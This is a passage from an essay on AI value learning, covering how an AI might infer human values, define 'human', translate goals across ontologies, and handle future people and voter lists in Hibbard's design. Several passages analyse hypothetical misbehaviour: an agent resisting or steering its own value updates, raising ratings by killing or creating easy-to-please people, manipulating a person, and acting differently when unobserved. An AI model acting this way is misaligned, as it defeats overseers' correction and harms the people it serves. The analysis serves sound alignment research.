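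The choice of assumption also depends on whom a person is compared with, which is the difficulty Lewis raised. The woman with dementia who tries to leave the house every morning may value going to work but plan as if she had not retired, or she may now value a walk. An assumption that the AI checked against healthy adults will probably favour the first explanation, while one designed for people with dementia might favour the second and lead the AI to open the door and go with her.

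The designers therefore can't choose a normative assumption without some idea of whom it is for. They might tell the AI to find the best assumption for each kind of being, but it would then need a standard for "best". If that standard is agreement with people's own accounts of what they want, it will come almost entirely from people who can give such accounts. So a world-model-first approach still has to deal with defining "human" when the AI is supposed to be reading values from the facts.

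Researchers could also try to change people to fit the assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in a way that matches the model a learning algorithm uses. That may be practical for adults whose job is to rate an AI's behaviour, but it isn't an option for a newborn.

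### Inferring values from other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx takes a more optimistic view of the evidence. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, he observes that people can predict someone's values without having seen them expressed in behavior. For example, he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never seen the cousin around scorpions. He infers this by assuming that the cousin values health, which a scorpion threatens.

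His formula makes this precise. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

De Font-Reaulx's main example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu has a value of −100 for her and staying well a value of 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it, so her expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −5 with it, a difference of 15. If the injection itself has a value of −2 for her, getting the vaccine is worth 13 to her overall. A simpler learner that saw her go to the clinic might conclude that she values vaccines for their own sake, and might keep offering them after flu had disappeared. His learner would infer that she goes to avoid flu, and could predict that she would also value a new drug that prevented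 it.

This is an improvement, particularly for an AI that may face inventions and disasters nobody has experienced. But it doesn't tell the AI which intrinsic values to start with. If all of Miriam's intrinsic values were reversed, so that flu was worth 100 and the injection 2, the formula would give the vaccine a value of −13. An anti-rational Miriam, who always chooses the worst option available, would still go to the clinic. An AI that started with these reversed values would apply the formula correctly and conclude that she would love to find a scorpion in her bedroom.

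De Font-Reaulx treats this problem separately and does not claim to have solved it, but he suggests that an AI can make progress by using what it already knows about a person. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies and the AI knows that he hates them, it can infer that he meant to pick up tuna. But to learn from Ben's past behaviour that he hates anchovies, the AI must already assume something about how his behaviour relates to his wants. The formula also assumes that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they value things that help them get what they want. De Font-Reaulx cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that brains compute expected value. If he is right, this supports the assumption for people whose brains work in the usual way, but how far it applies to other people remains open.

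He also asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The formula can calculate what the smoker values now and what they would value with accurate beliefs. Choosing between the two is a question about what the AI ought to do, and he leaves it open.

### What people value and what is valuable

The smoker's case involves two questions, what someone values and what is valuable, meaning worth wanting whether or not anyone wants it. If everyone in a society enjoyed watching animals fight, a complete world model would show that they valued the fights, but many people would deny that the fights were valuable.

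Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. The comparison blurs the distinction between whether the facts determine a person's values and whether an AI can infer those values. On most views, what Maria wants is itself a fact about her, and de Font-Reaulx explicitly treats values as psychological facts. The theorem shows that even an AI that favours simple explanations can't infer this fact from her behaviour alone, but it leaves open whether the fact exists. Lewis could accept the theorem and still hold that the physical facts about Karl determine what he desires, because an AI might have all those facts but lack the principles for interpreting them. Hume's argument applies to whether the AI ought to give Maria what she wants.

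Moral realists believe that some things are valuable independently of anyone's opinion, but they disagree about whether a complete theory of the world would include moral facts. Some identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about well-being, and would expect the AI's model to contain them, though perhaps not labeled as moral. Others think that moral facts are additional to the natural facts and don't cause anything to happen. If so, an AI could predict every event without representing any moral facts.

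Anti-realists would expect the model to contain people's attitudes, the arguments they find persuasive and the history of their views. They don't believe that any further fact makes these attitudes right or wrong. Many would still want an AI to correct for ignorance, as Yudkowsky does when he ties what is right to what a speaker's extrapolated volition would favour. A world model could in principle contain the facts about minds that such a theory needs, but not a reason to choose that theory over another.

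The origins of people's attitudes could be a problem for realists. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. Suppose the AI found that people put their own children first only because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A realist might then doubt that this attitude reflects a moral truth, and an AI that had learned human values accurately would have learned that attitude too. An anti-realist has less reason to worry, although Maria might still want to reconsider one of her values once she knew where it came from.

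Even if the realists are right and there is a true reward function, the designers would still have to choose assumptions. Turchin and Denkenberger report Armstrong's argument that nobody yet has a satisfactory definition of that function, and that it is very hard to make a learning process converge on something undefined.

### What would settle the question

Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for an AI that starts with a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring labelled "bias". In the optimistic scenario, the AI learns roughly what a preference is from the labels, and can then use psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction as information about what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The AI would treat a psychology paper only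 as something a human predictably wrote, and it would make large errors in cases the labels did not cover. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories would not be well defined.

Armstrong gives some reasons for pessimism. The brain reuses its machinery, so moral feelings about purity draw on disgust, and he thinks anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste. Researchers could test whether this pessimism is justified by labelling some biases for an AI, leaving others, such as hindsight bias or racial bias, unlabelled, and checking whether it classified those as people do. If a handful of labels were enough, and worked for people from different cultures, the AI would still need a normative assumption, but people could supply it with little effort.

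It would also help to compare assumptions by having an AI estimate Maria's values separately from her regrets, from what she approves of and from what she enjoys. If the estimates nearly always agreed on important decisions, the designers' choice of assumption would hardly matter. If they often disagreed, no further facts about Maria would show which to follow, and somebody would have to decide, preferably with her help.

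The AI's estimates are harder to check for people who can't speak for themselves. Patients who recover from a period of confusion can sometimes say what they were trying to do, and researchers could compare their accounts with the estimates. These accounts would be imperfect, because a recovered patient might judge by the values they hold now. A newborn or a chimpanzee could give no such account, so the designers would have to rely on an assumption they had tested only on others.

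## Whether a predictive model contains a usable concept of a human

A normative assumption has to refer to something in the AI's model. If designers tell an AI to treat Maria's regrets as evidence about her values, it can follow the instruction only if its model contains counterparts to both Maria and regret. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding such counterparts in a learned model.

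A perfect predictor could still lack a usable concept of a human. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures.

### Moving a goal to a new model

An AI's goal can also become undefined when its model of the world improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all.

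De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. His models have a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to another state, and the agent's sensors show something that depends on that state. The method looks for a map, φ, that gives the probability that each state *s* of the new model corresponds to each state *t* of the old one. The new utility function is then

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · U_old(*t*)

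The method also looks for a second map in the opposite direction. It ignores the names of the states and chooses the pair of maps that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Corresponding states should also produce the same sensor readings.

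In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program found the map in the second column below. The last column shows how the same map would affect a different goal, standing in the third cell.

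| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over exactly, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal moves to the fourth cell, which is correct if the designers wanted the agent to stand next to the right-hand end, but not if they wanted it two steps from the left. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the old model doesn't show which they meant. "Human" has the same problem. Today, the beings that talk about their plans are also living bodies with human DNA, but an emulation would talk about its plans without having such a body.

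The map also has to match every new state to something in the old model, because its probabilities add up to 1. It can't represent the possibility that the old concept no longer applies. An AI that used this method might therefore treat a new kind of being as half human only because that gave the best fit.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for this class of models, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change, and becomes infeasible to compute for large models. His program also found different solutions depending on where it started, and he reports the best of ten runs. The most serious limitation for a world-model-first approach is that the method needs an old model in which the designers have already stated the goal. An AI that starts without any definition of "human" has no such model, and the nearest substitute is the model in people's heads.

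### The person's concepts or the AI's

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor considered two ways for an AI to learn values from a person's behaviour when the AI's concepts differ from the person's. The AI could try to learn the person's ontology along with their values, or express the values directly in its own ontology.

Most inverse reinforcement learning takes the second option, because it doesn't distinguish between the two ontologies. In effect, it treats people as if they plan with the AI's model of the world, which Taylor thought psychologically implausible. For example, Maria might take antibiotics for a cold because she believes they kill whatever causes colds. An AI that models colds as viral, and assumes Maria does too, has to conclude that she either likes taking antibiotics or has made a mistake. To explain the mistake properly, the AI needs an account of what Maria thinks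 a cold is, which requires her ontology.

Taylor therefore preferred the first option, but the AI must then use what it has learned to make plans. It could choose plans that would work according to Maria's model of the world. This uses the AI's ability to search far more plans than she could, but not its better predictions, so the AI might arrange a very efficient supply of antibiotics. Alternatively, it could use a map like de Blanc's to translate her values into its own model, and then plan using everything it knows.

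Taylor concluded that this map would have to be extremely powerful and reliable. Suppose Maria's model of the world includes how much control she has over her own life. If the AI considers manipulating her, the map has to translate the result into a state in which she has little control. Otherwise, the AI could manipulate her without counting any loss. This requirement made Taylor quite pessimistic about the proposal. She also set aside the problem of locating the humans in the AI's environment, though she thought solving it might be necessary in practice.

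Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that ontology identification was the right problem to work on. He thought the main difficulty was working out what people want, even given ideal data about their behaviour, the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns. He thought any solution to this problem would also deal with ontology, whereas translating concepts would not reveal what anyone wanted. He also doubted that human knowledge consists of simplified facts about a physical model. He observed that facts about his dog are in some sense facts about particles, but nobody represents them that way.

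He suggested avoiding both problems by relying on predictions of human behaviour. If the AI could predict how Maria would judge an unfamiliar plan, it would not need to find her values among its internal variables. Hibbard's second agent works this way, asking modelled people for ratings. Taylor largely agreed and became more interested in approaches that avoid ontology identification, though she still thought a limited version of it would be useful for concrete physical tasks, such as making diamonds.

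Christiano's suggestion is good if the AI already knows whose judgements to predict. It doesn't help the AI decide whether the emulation's judgements count. The AI could ask people about that too, but it would have to know which people to ask.

### Why one strawberry needs a whole world

Charlie Steiner has argued that an AI would get strange results if it looked for a person's values in the model that predicts best. It might conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2", because he emits it with every breath, and in a model that describes the world as molecules this would be among the most reliable facts about him.

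Steiner's argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "the intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner imagines designers who want an AI to learn that someone wants to eat a strawberry. They train it to predict the world as well as it can, which gives it what he calls a native ontology. They then add rules for treating one object as an agent with desires. Steiner thinks this fails because the rules cover only the person. The desire also involves eating and strawberries, and people understand both in terms of what humans can do and might want. A precise biochemical model of the strawberry would not help state the desire.

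The AI therefore needs a second model of the whole world as it appears to the person. *The AI is the model* compares the person's world to that of a tick, which consists largely of things to climb and mammals it recognises by smell and warmth. Even if an AI could turn a person's view of the world into a utility function over entire histories, the function would be far too large to use. The AI would have to keep consulting the model of the person while planning, so designers could not extract the values and discard the rest.

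Steiner also argues that more training in prediction would not produce this second model, since its purpose is to differ from the best predictor. Making the AI predict efficiently with limited resources might not be enough either. People have used several psychological theories over the centuries, so efficiency alone doesn't lead to a single theory. He concludes that the AI needs information from humans about how they understand humans.

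*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a similar question while discussing whether an AI could learn to translate its model into human terms from a limited set of factual questions and answers. One participant asks where the AI would get an understanding of human values, if translation requires one, since the designers deliberately included only factual questions. Another replies that it might come from the assumption that a true boundary exists between correct and incorrect answers. In that case, the designers would be supplying something the data did not contain.

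Steiner also applies his argument to identifying humans. Some methods assume that whatever produces the AI's data is an agent and try to cooperate with it. But the data about Maria come from her, her kitchen, the light in the room and, ultimately, the entire universe. An AI that can model only part of this might settle on a part that doesn't correspond to a person.

He proposes that the AI learn the model of people and the standard for judging that model together. Otherwise, designers would need some account of human values before they could tell whether a method had learned those values well. So far he has described what a solution should do more than how to build one. Designers could still build a predictive model first, as long as they don't expect to find human values ready-made in it.

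### The case for shared concepts

The opposing view is that an AI would probably develop many of our concepts without help. John Wentworth, who has done the most to develop this view, calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. For example, an engineer who wants to know how a tank of gas will affect the rest of a factory can use the gas's temperature and ignore the position of each molecule. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this sort and many kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

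One argument that a predictive model does contain a usable concept of a human builds on the earlier reply to Yudkowsky's calculation about labelled pictures. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the likely meanings in mind before they hear a word, and different children must have similar meanings in mind.

Wentworth and Lorell have worked out when one mind's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

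- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the variable, the first set of observations tells her nothing more about the second.
- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it in either half of the tank, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules on the left by examining those on the right.

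Bob's hidden variables must also explain everything that the two sets of observations have in common. That includes Alice's natural latent, which can be worked out from either set, so Bob's variables must contain the information in her latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. They also prove the converse, that Alice has no such guarantee if her variable isn't natural, because Bob might use one set of observations as his explanation.

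The theorem is encouraging about some concepts of a person. A sample from Maria's left hand and another from her right foot would each reveal her genome, which explains much of what the samples share. Both also reflect her age and health, but "organism with this genome" is roughly the right kind of concept. However, this definition counts identical twins as one person and leaves out emulations. The concept designers want, a person whose values count, might be much less natural.

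The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into observations, as well as on their predictions. Natural latents don't always exist, and when one does, the theorem shows that Bob's model contains the information but doesn't show where it is or how to extract it.

### Trees, logs and people

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, an AI with a good world model should have a concept that covers ordinary humans. Billions of people share anatomy, language and ways of pursuing goals, so knowing that something is human allows many predictions about it. Boundary cases are harder. In an online debate about trees, Steiner asked whether an acorn is a tree, or a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag, or a log stripped of its bark. He expected cultures to disagree about such cases, and individuals to answer differently in different contexts.

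A defender of natural abstractions replied that a category can be precise without having a sharp boundary. For example, a cluster of measurements can have an average of exactly 3.55 and a variance of exactly 2.08 even if it's unclear whether a measurement of 7 belongs to it. Similarly, "tree" could refer to a definite pattern in the world even if there is no definite answer to whether a log is a tree.

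This is a reasonable account of how concepts work, and it suggests that an AI might recognise an embryo or an emulation as an unusual case. But a value learner also has to decide whether to count such cases. Its decision about emulations, for example, determines whether they have a say in choosing the future. The exact average of the cluster gives no reason to decide either way.

The word "human" may also fit more than one natural concept. A biologist's concept includes embryos and excludes brain emulations, while a psychologist's might do the reverse. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* responds to Steiner's complaint that there are too many such candidates by proposing that some concepts are more natural than others, depending on how strongly efficient learners favour them. An AI could use this to identify the most natural concept, but that would not show that it was the one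 people wanted. A commenter on the post makes much the same objection about human values.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes what might happen if the hypothesis failed badly. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own alien version of "humans", and could replace people with things that used fewer resources and that nobody else would call human. He thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

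Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap between human and AI concepts, and wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more differences in concepts that concern actions, and the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which might have no counterpart in an AI that never experiences effort. He considers human values heavily reflective.

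Another participant gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are *not* reflective. Someone objected to "marriage" because, after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while their neighbours might say that they had. "Human" seems to resemble "apple" when it names a species and "marriage" when it determines who has a say. If so, an AI could share the first sense of "human" with us and have no concept that matched the second.

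More capable AIs might also need fewer of our shortcuts. People treat a coin toss as a matter of chance because they can't calculate how the coin will spin. A mind that could calculate it would have less use for the concept of a fair coin. Similarly, people explain each other's behavior by beliefs and desires partly because they can't track each other's neurons. It is unclear whether an AI that could track them would still use those concepts.

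### What separately trained models share

Researchers can investigate part of this disagreement by training neural networks separately and comparing their representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text.

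Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested the claim with 1,024 pictures and their matching texts. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, for a total of 204 model pairs. Some of their measures were global and compared the overall pattern of similarities among all the items, while others were local. One local measure finds the ten items closest to each picture in the vision model and the ten closest to the matching text in the language model, then counts how many items the two lists share. If the two models had nothing in common, about 1% would match by chance.

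Gröger and colleagues found two faults in earlier comparisons. Networks that use more numbers to represent each input get higher global scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match, which favours networks with more layers. Two ten-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two thirty-layer networks have 900.

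To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own texts, and calculated the scores again. Any similarity that remained had to be accidental. They then counted only the part of the true score that exceeded a threshold which shuffled data rarely reached:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.6, for example, an impressive raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.25.

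The correction affected the two kinds of measure very differently. The table shows how closely each score followed the language models' ability, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Measure | Kind | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Local | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

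As models became more capable, their representations became more similar in which items were close to each other, but not in how far apart the items were. Tests with video showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues named their narrower conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

This is some evidence for shared concepts. MAE and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, but two of the five families of vision models were versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, so some of the agreement may come from text. The evidence is also more relevant to ordinary humans than to unusual ones. Two models that agree on near neighbours will probably both group a nurse with a doctor, but they may not agree on where the group ends, and their lack of agreement about distances gives some reason to doubt that they do.

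The global result is still in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret.

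Models may also resemble each other because engineers build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their average similarity, as measured by CKA, was 0.864 before training and 0.612 afterwards. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the early processing of the input and did not extend to reasoning. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable without correction, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but a resemblance that exists before training can't come from learning about the world.

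*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis still needs a criterion for what a representation is about. Without one, researchers could mistake accidental correlations for a shared representation of reality. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), hardly anyone has studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind of model a value learner needs to plan.

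Evidence about the concept of a person is much thinner. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two early language models, ELMo and BERT, without specifying the categories in advance. It found a category for people in ELMo and one for dates in BERT. The method can easily miss categories, so BERT may also have had a concept of people. Both models are very old by the standards of the field.

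None of these studies tests "human" at its boundaries. Researchers could use only ordinary examples to find the direction or region that separates people from other things in several independently trained models. They could then check where each model places embryos, cryonics patients, emulations and chimpanzees. If the models classified these cases differently, the concept would depend on accidents of training. If their classifications matched each other but not most people's judgments, the models would share a natural concept close to "human", but it would be the wrong one for identifying whose values to learn.

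### Predicting text before learning how to behave

Language models offer a rough test of learning a world model first, because their developers train them in two stages. A model first learns to predict a very large amount of text. The developers then train it to behave as they want, for example with sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. Nobody defines "human" before the first stage, and the second uses far less data. Steiner once planned to consider, apparently without much hope, whether the early model GPT-2 could solve the problem if someone asked it what the human wanted. Current models answer such questions much better.

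*Convergence of abstractions* describes the hope behind building the world model first. If the model represents human values accurately enough, engineers could build a relatively simple system that takes this representation as its target. According to the page, this is far from a sufficient plan for a safe superintelligence, but it could be an important stage in one.

There are good reasons to expect a predictive model to represent humans and their values. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that treating people as having goals is an efficient way to predict anything that depends on them. An AI might even represent the values that people are trying and failing to put into words, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting students' mistakes. A system also needn't share our values to represent them. A commenter on *People who want different things might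 make different abstractions* notes that two people who like different foods still share the concept of food.

But by the same reasoning, an AI could know what humans value without acting on it. The participant who expected AIs to represent human values saw little reason for those representations to relate to the AI's own values in a way people would like. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably aim an AI at an intended goal, even if its model contains a suitable concept. Wentworth shares this doubt, although he is more optimistic that the model will contain such a concept. Another reader compared a language model to an actor who plays Abraham Lincoln convincingly on a film set but behaves quite differently when the police stop him on the way home.

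A model's good answers about ethics are evidence only that it can predict what people want. To test whether it also acts on that knowledge, researchers would have to compare its actions with its predictions, including in situations unlike its training and when it has something to gain by ignoring those predictions.

People wrote the text that language models are trained on, and they had already divided the world into humans, cats and strawberries. A model that learns to predict their sentences has to learn their categories. In Steiner's terms, language models have had information from humans about humans from the beginning. This makes them a promising source of human concepts, but the fact that they learn these concepts is weak evidence that an AI trained on camera images or particle physics would learn them by itself.

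Looking for one representation of human values may also be a mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares how organisms acquire values with how language models learn them from texts and feedback. It argues that human values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function could capture them. If that is right, a language model might predict people's judgements very well without containing anything that engineers could extract and use as a goal. The engineers would have to rely on its predictions instead, much as Christiano suggested.

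The text used in the first stage of training includes conflicting views about who counts, from court rulings about embryos to science fiction about emulations and centuries of argument about animals. A model trained to predict this text can continue an argument on either side, depending on whose argument it is. It represents the disagreement about what a human is, but it can predict the text accurately without resolving it. When the developers train the model to give one answer in the second stage, they choose the definition themselves or leave the choice to the people who rate its replies.

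## People who do not exist yet and a humanity that changes

A complete model of the present world does not contain the people who will be born in 2150. The AI could predict which children would be born if it followed a particular plan, and perhaps what they would want as adults, but a different plan would lead to different children. So the AI can't first find out what future people value and then choose a plan to suit them, because its choice of plan helps determine who they are.

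The philosopher Derek Parfit explored a version of this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, if a couple had conceived a child even a split second later, a different sperm cell would very probably have fertilised the egg, producing a different child. A policy that changes daily life on a large scale therefore changes who exists later. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. If the community had conserved its resources, the people living in the worse period would never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice has not made any of them worse off, yet it seems wrong.

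This undermines an obvious way to check an AI's decisions, asking the people who live with the results whether they are glad of them. People born after the depletion could truthfully say yes, since they owe their existence to it, and so could people born after conservation. Bostrom and Shulman are similarly cautious about digital minds. They think nobody should create a mind that will probably have a miserable life, even if it would be glad to exist, partly because its makers might have engineered that approval.

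Counting well-being regardless of who has it avoids this problem but leads to another. Suppose conservation would produce 5 billion people with an average well-being of 0.8, and depletion would produce 10 billion different people with an average of 0.5. Conservation has the higher average, but depletion has the higher total, 5 billion to 4 billion. Parfit showed that adding up well-being also favours an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with excellent lives, which he called the repugnant conclusion. An AI could get every number in these comparisons from a world model, but it could not learn from the model whether to use the total or the average.

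### Why Hibbard would not leave the list alone

Hibbard avoids much of this by not consulting future people. His agent averages ratings from the set *D* as it stands when the first agent's record ends. If the agent instead averaged the ratings of everyone alive in the future it was considering, it could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. For example, if 100 people rated their world at 0.5, creating 900 more who rated everything at 1 would raise the average to 0.95 without improving the lives of the original 100. When *D* contains only those 100, the agent gains nothing by creating the others.

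The drawback is that the agent's goal goes out of date. Hibbard expects people's values to change as they become richer, more intelligent and better educated. He thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve values people used to hold, and asks whether anyone today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wants the agent to relearn people's values periodically and redefine its utility function to match.

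An agent that could choose whether to update would often refuse, because a version of itself with different aims would do worse by its present standards. Hibbard deals with this by making the update part of the agent's definition instead of one of its possible actions. But an agent that foresaw the next update might still influence what it would learn from it. For example, it might steer schools towards teaching this year's values so that its later self would pursue the same aims. Its present raters might dislike that and give such a future a low score, but they might give it a high one if they were proud of their values.

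Deaths also affect the list. Suppose three people rate a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.60. If the calculation dropped anyone who was going to die, the agent could raise the average to 0.85 by killing the third person. Hibbard considers removing people only after they have died, between one decision and the next. This would give the agent no motive to kill, but he objects that the removal would be inconsistent with a method that otherwise chooses everything to maximise expected utility. He prefers to keep the dead in *D* with a value of 0. Killing the third person would then lower the average to 0.57 instead of raising it to 0.85. After the death, the 0 has no further effect on the agent's choices, as with the cryonics patient.

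This is another reason Hibbard rejects the rule based only on the lowest rating. Under that rule, one dead member with a value of 0 would make every future equally bad, so the agent could never improve anything.

### Letting the members choose new members

Hibbard's equations do not say how to add people to *D*. He suggests that at each step *D* could consist of everyone whom a consensus of the previous members judges to be human. This would let in "new beings created by novel means" who deserve representation. Who gets included depends heavily on what counts as a consensus. The idea resembles the reflexive definition of personhood, in which known persons say who else is a person.

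Suppose *D* has 100 members. If consensus means unanimity, one objector can exclude every newcomer, including babies born to the other 99. If it means two-thirds, 67 votes are enough. If 70 members vote to admit an emulation of Karl and any copies of it, and someone then runs 1,000 copies, *D* has 1,100 members, about 91% of them copies. A later admission needs 734 votes, so the copies can admit whomever they like, even if all the original members object. They would also dominate the average that determines what the AI does.

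The copies don't need anything like 1,000 places to take control:

| Copies of Karl | Places in *D* | Copies' share | What the copies can do if they vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 9% | Influence close votes |
| 51 | 151 | 34% | Block any newcomer |
| 200 | 300 | 67% | Admit any newcomer |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | Admit any newcomer |

The rule also creates problems with members already on the list. The dead stay in *D* but cannot vote, so if 40 of the 100 members died, the 60 survivors could never reach 67 votes. The designers would need to count only living members. Read literally, the rule also puts existing members to a new vote at every step. Under a two-thirds rule, 67 members could declare that the other 33 were not human. Of those 67, 45 could then exclude 22, and 30 of the 45 could exclude another 15. Designers could prevent this by forbidding expulsions, but then no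 later vote could reverse a mistaken admission.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. One possible modification would give all of Karl's copies a single shared vote, one out of 101. That seems fair when the copies are first made. After 50 years of separate lives, though, they might disagree as much as siblings do, and each could reasonably complain about having only a thousandth of a vote.

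Regulation avoids having to divide votes, but somebody has to decide which minds people may create. Bostrom and Shulman favor minds whose preferences, taken together, do not conflict strongly with the existing population's, especially if the new minds will be powerful. This would make a shared society easier to sustain. It also comes close to what Hibbard wanted to prevent, because the easiest way to avoid conflict is to create beings who want what everyone else wants.

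### Who votes on who may vote

Political philosophers had already met this difficulty in ordinary elections. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland's future, which could be put to voters in Northern Ireland, the whole United Kingdom, or the island of Ireland. Two committed democrats could disagree about which referendum would be fair. Voting on who should take part would not help, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on that.

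In a pioneering 1983 paper on this boundary problem, Frederick Whelan concluded that democracy cannot settle it, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and so presupposes that the group exists. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if democratic theory does not specify who belongs to the group, people can choose its members however they like without violating any democratic principle. An AI company could let only its shareholders decide who joins *D*, and the procedure would then be as democratic as a vote of all humanity.

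In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) reply that a decision need not be democratic "all the way down". They imagine a monarch who sets up a fair voting system just before being forced to give up power. The people's later decisions are democratic even though nobody voted on the system. This is a good answer to the objection that Hibbard's first list is illegitimate merely because designers wrote it, but it doesn't show that the list contains the right people. They think who should be included depends on the reasons for valuing democracy, and they expect people with different reasons to reach different answers.

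A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, supports it with a hypothetical nuclear test. The United States can hold the test in Nevada, where the fallout will harm Americans, or near the Mexican border, where it will harm only Mexicans. A large majority of American voters choose the border. The Mexicans should have had a say in the decision, even though the vote itself was flawless.

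Whelan objects that this principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers that it is an ideal for judging institutions and need not be a practical voting procedure. An AI that could model everyone might be able to follow the principle directly by questioning a different group of modelled people for each decision, but it would still need an account of people's interests to work out whom the decision affected. Arrhenius accepts that, on his reading of the principle, nobody can tell how democratic an institution is without knowing what interests people have.

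The principle is much harder to apply to people who do not exist yet. Different people will exist depending on whether the AI depletes resources or conserves them, so it cannot know whom its decision affects until it has chosen. Arrhenius suggests that proxies could represent future generations, who cannot take part because they are "simply not around". A proxy could argue for clean water on behalf of whoever is alive in 2150, since almost anyone would want it. But on how many people there should be, or whether they should have biological bodies, different possible populations would give the proxy different instructions.

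### Values that change while the AI is learning them

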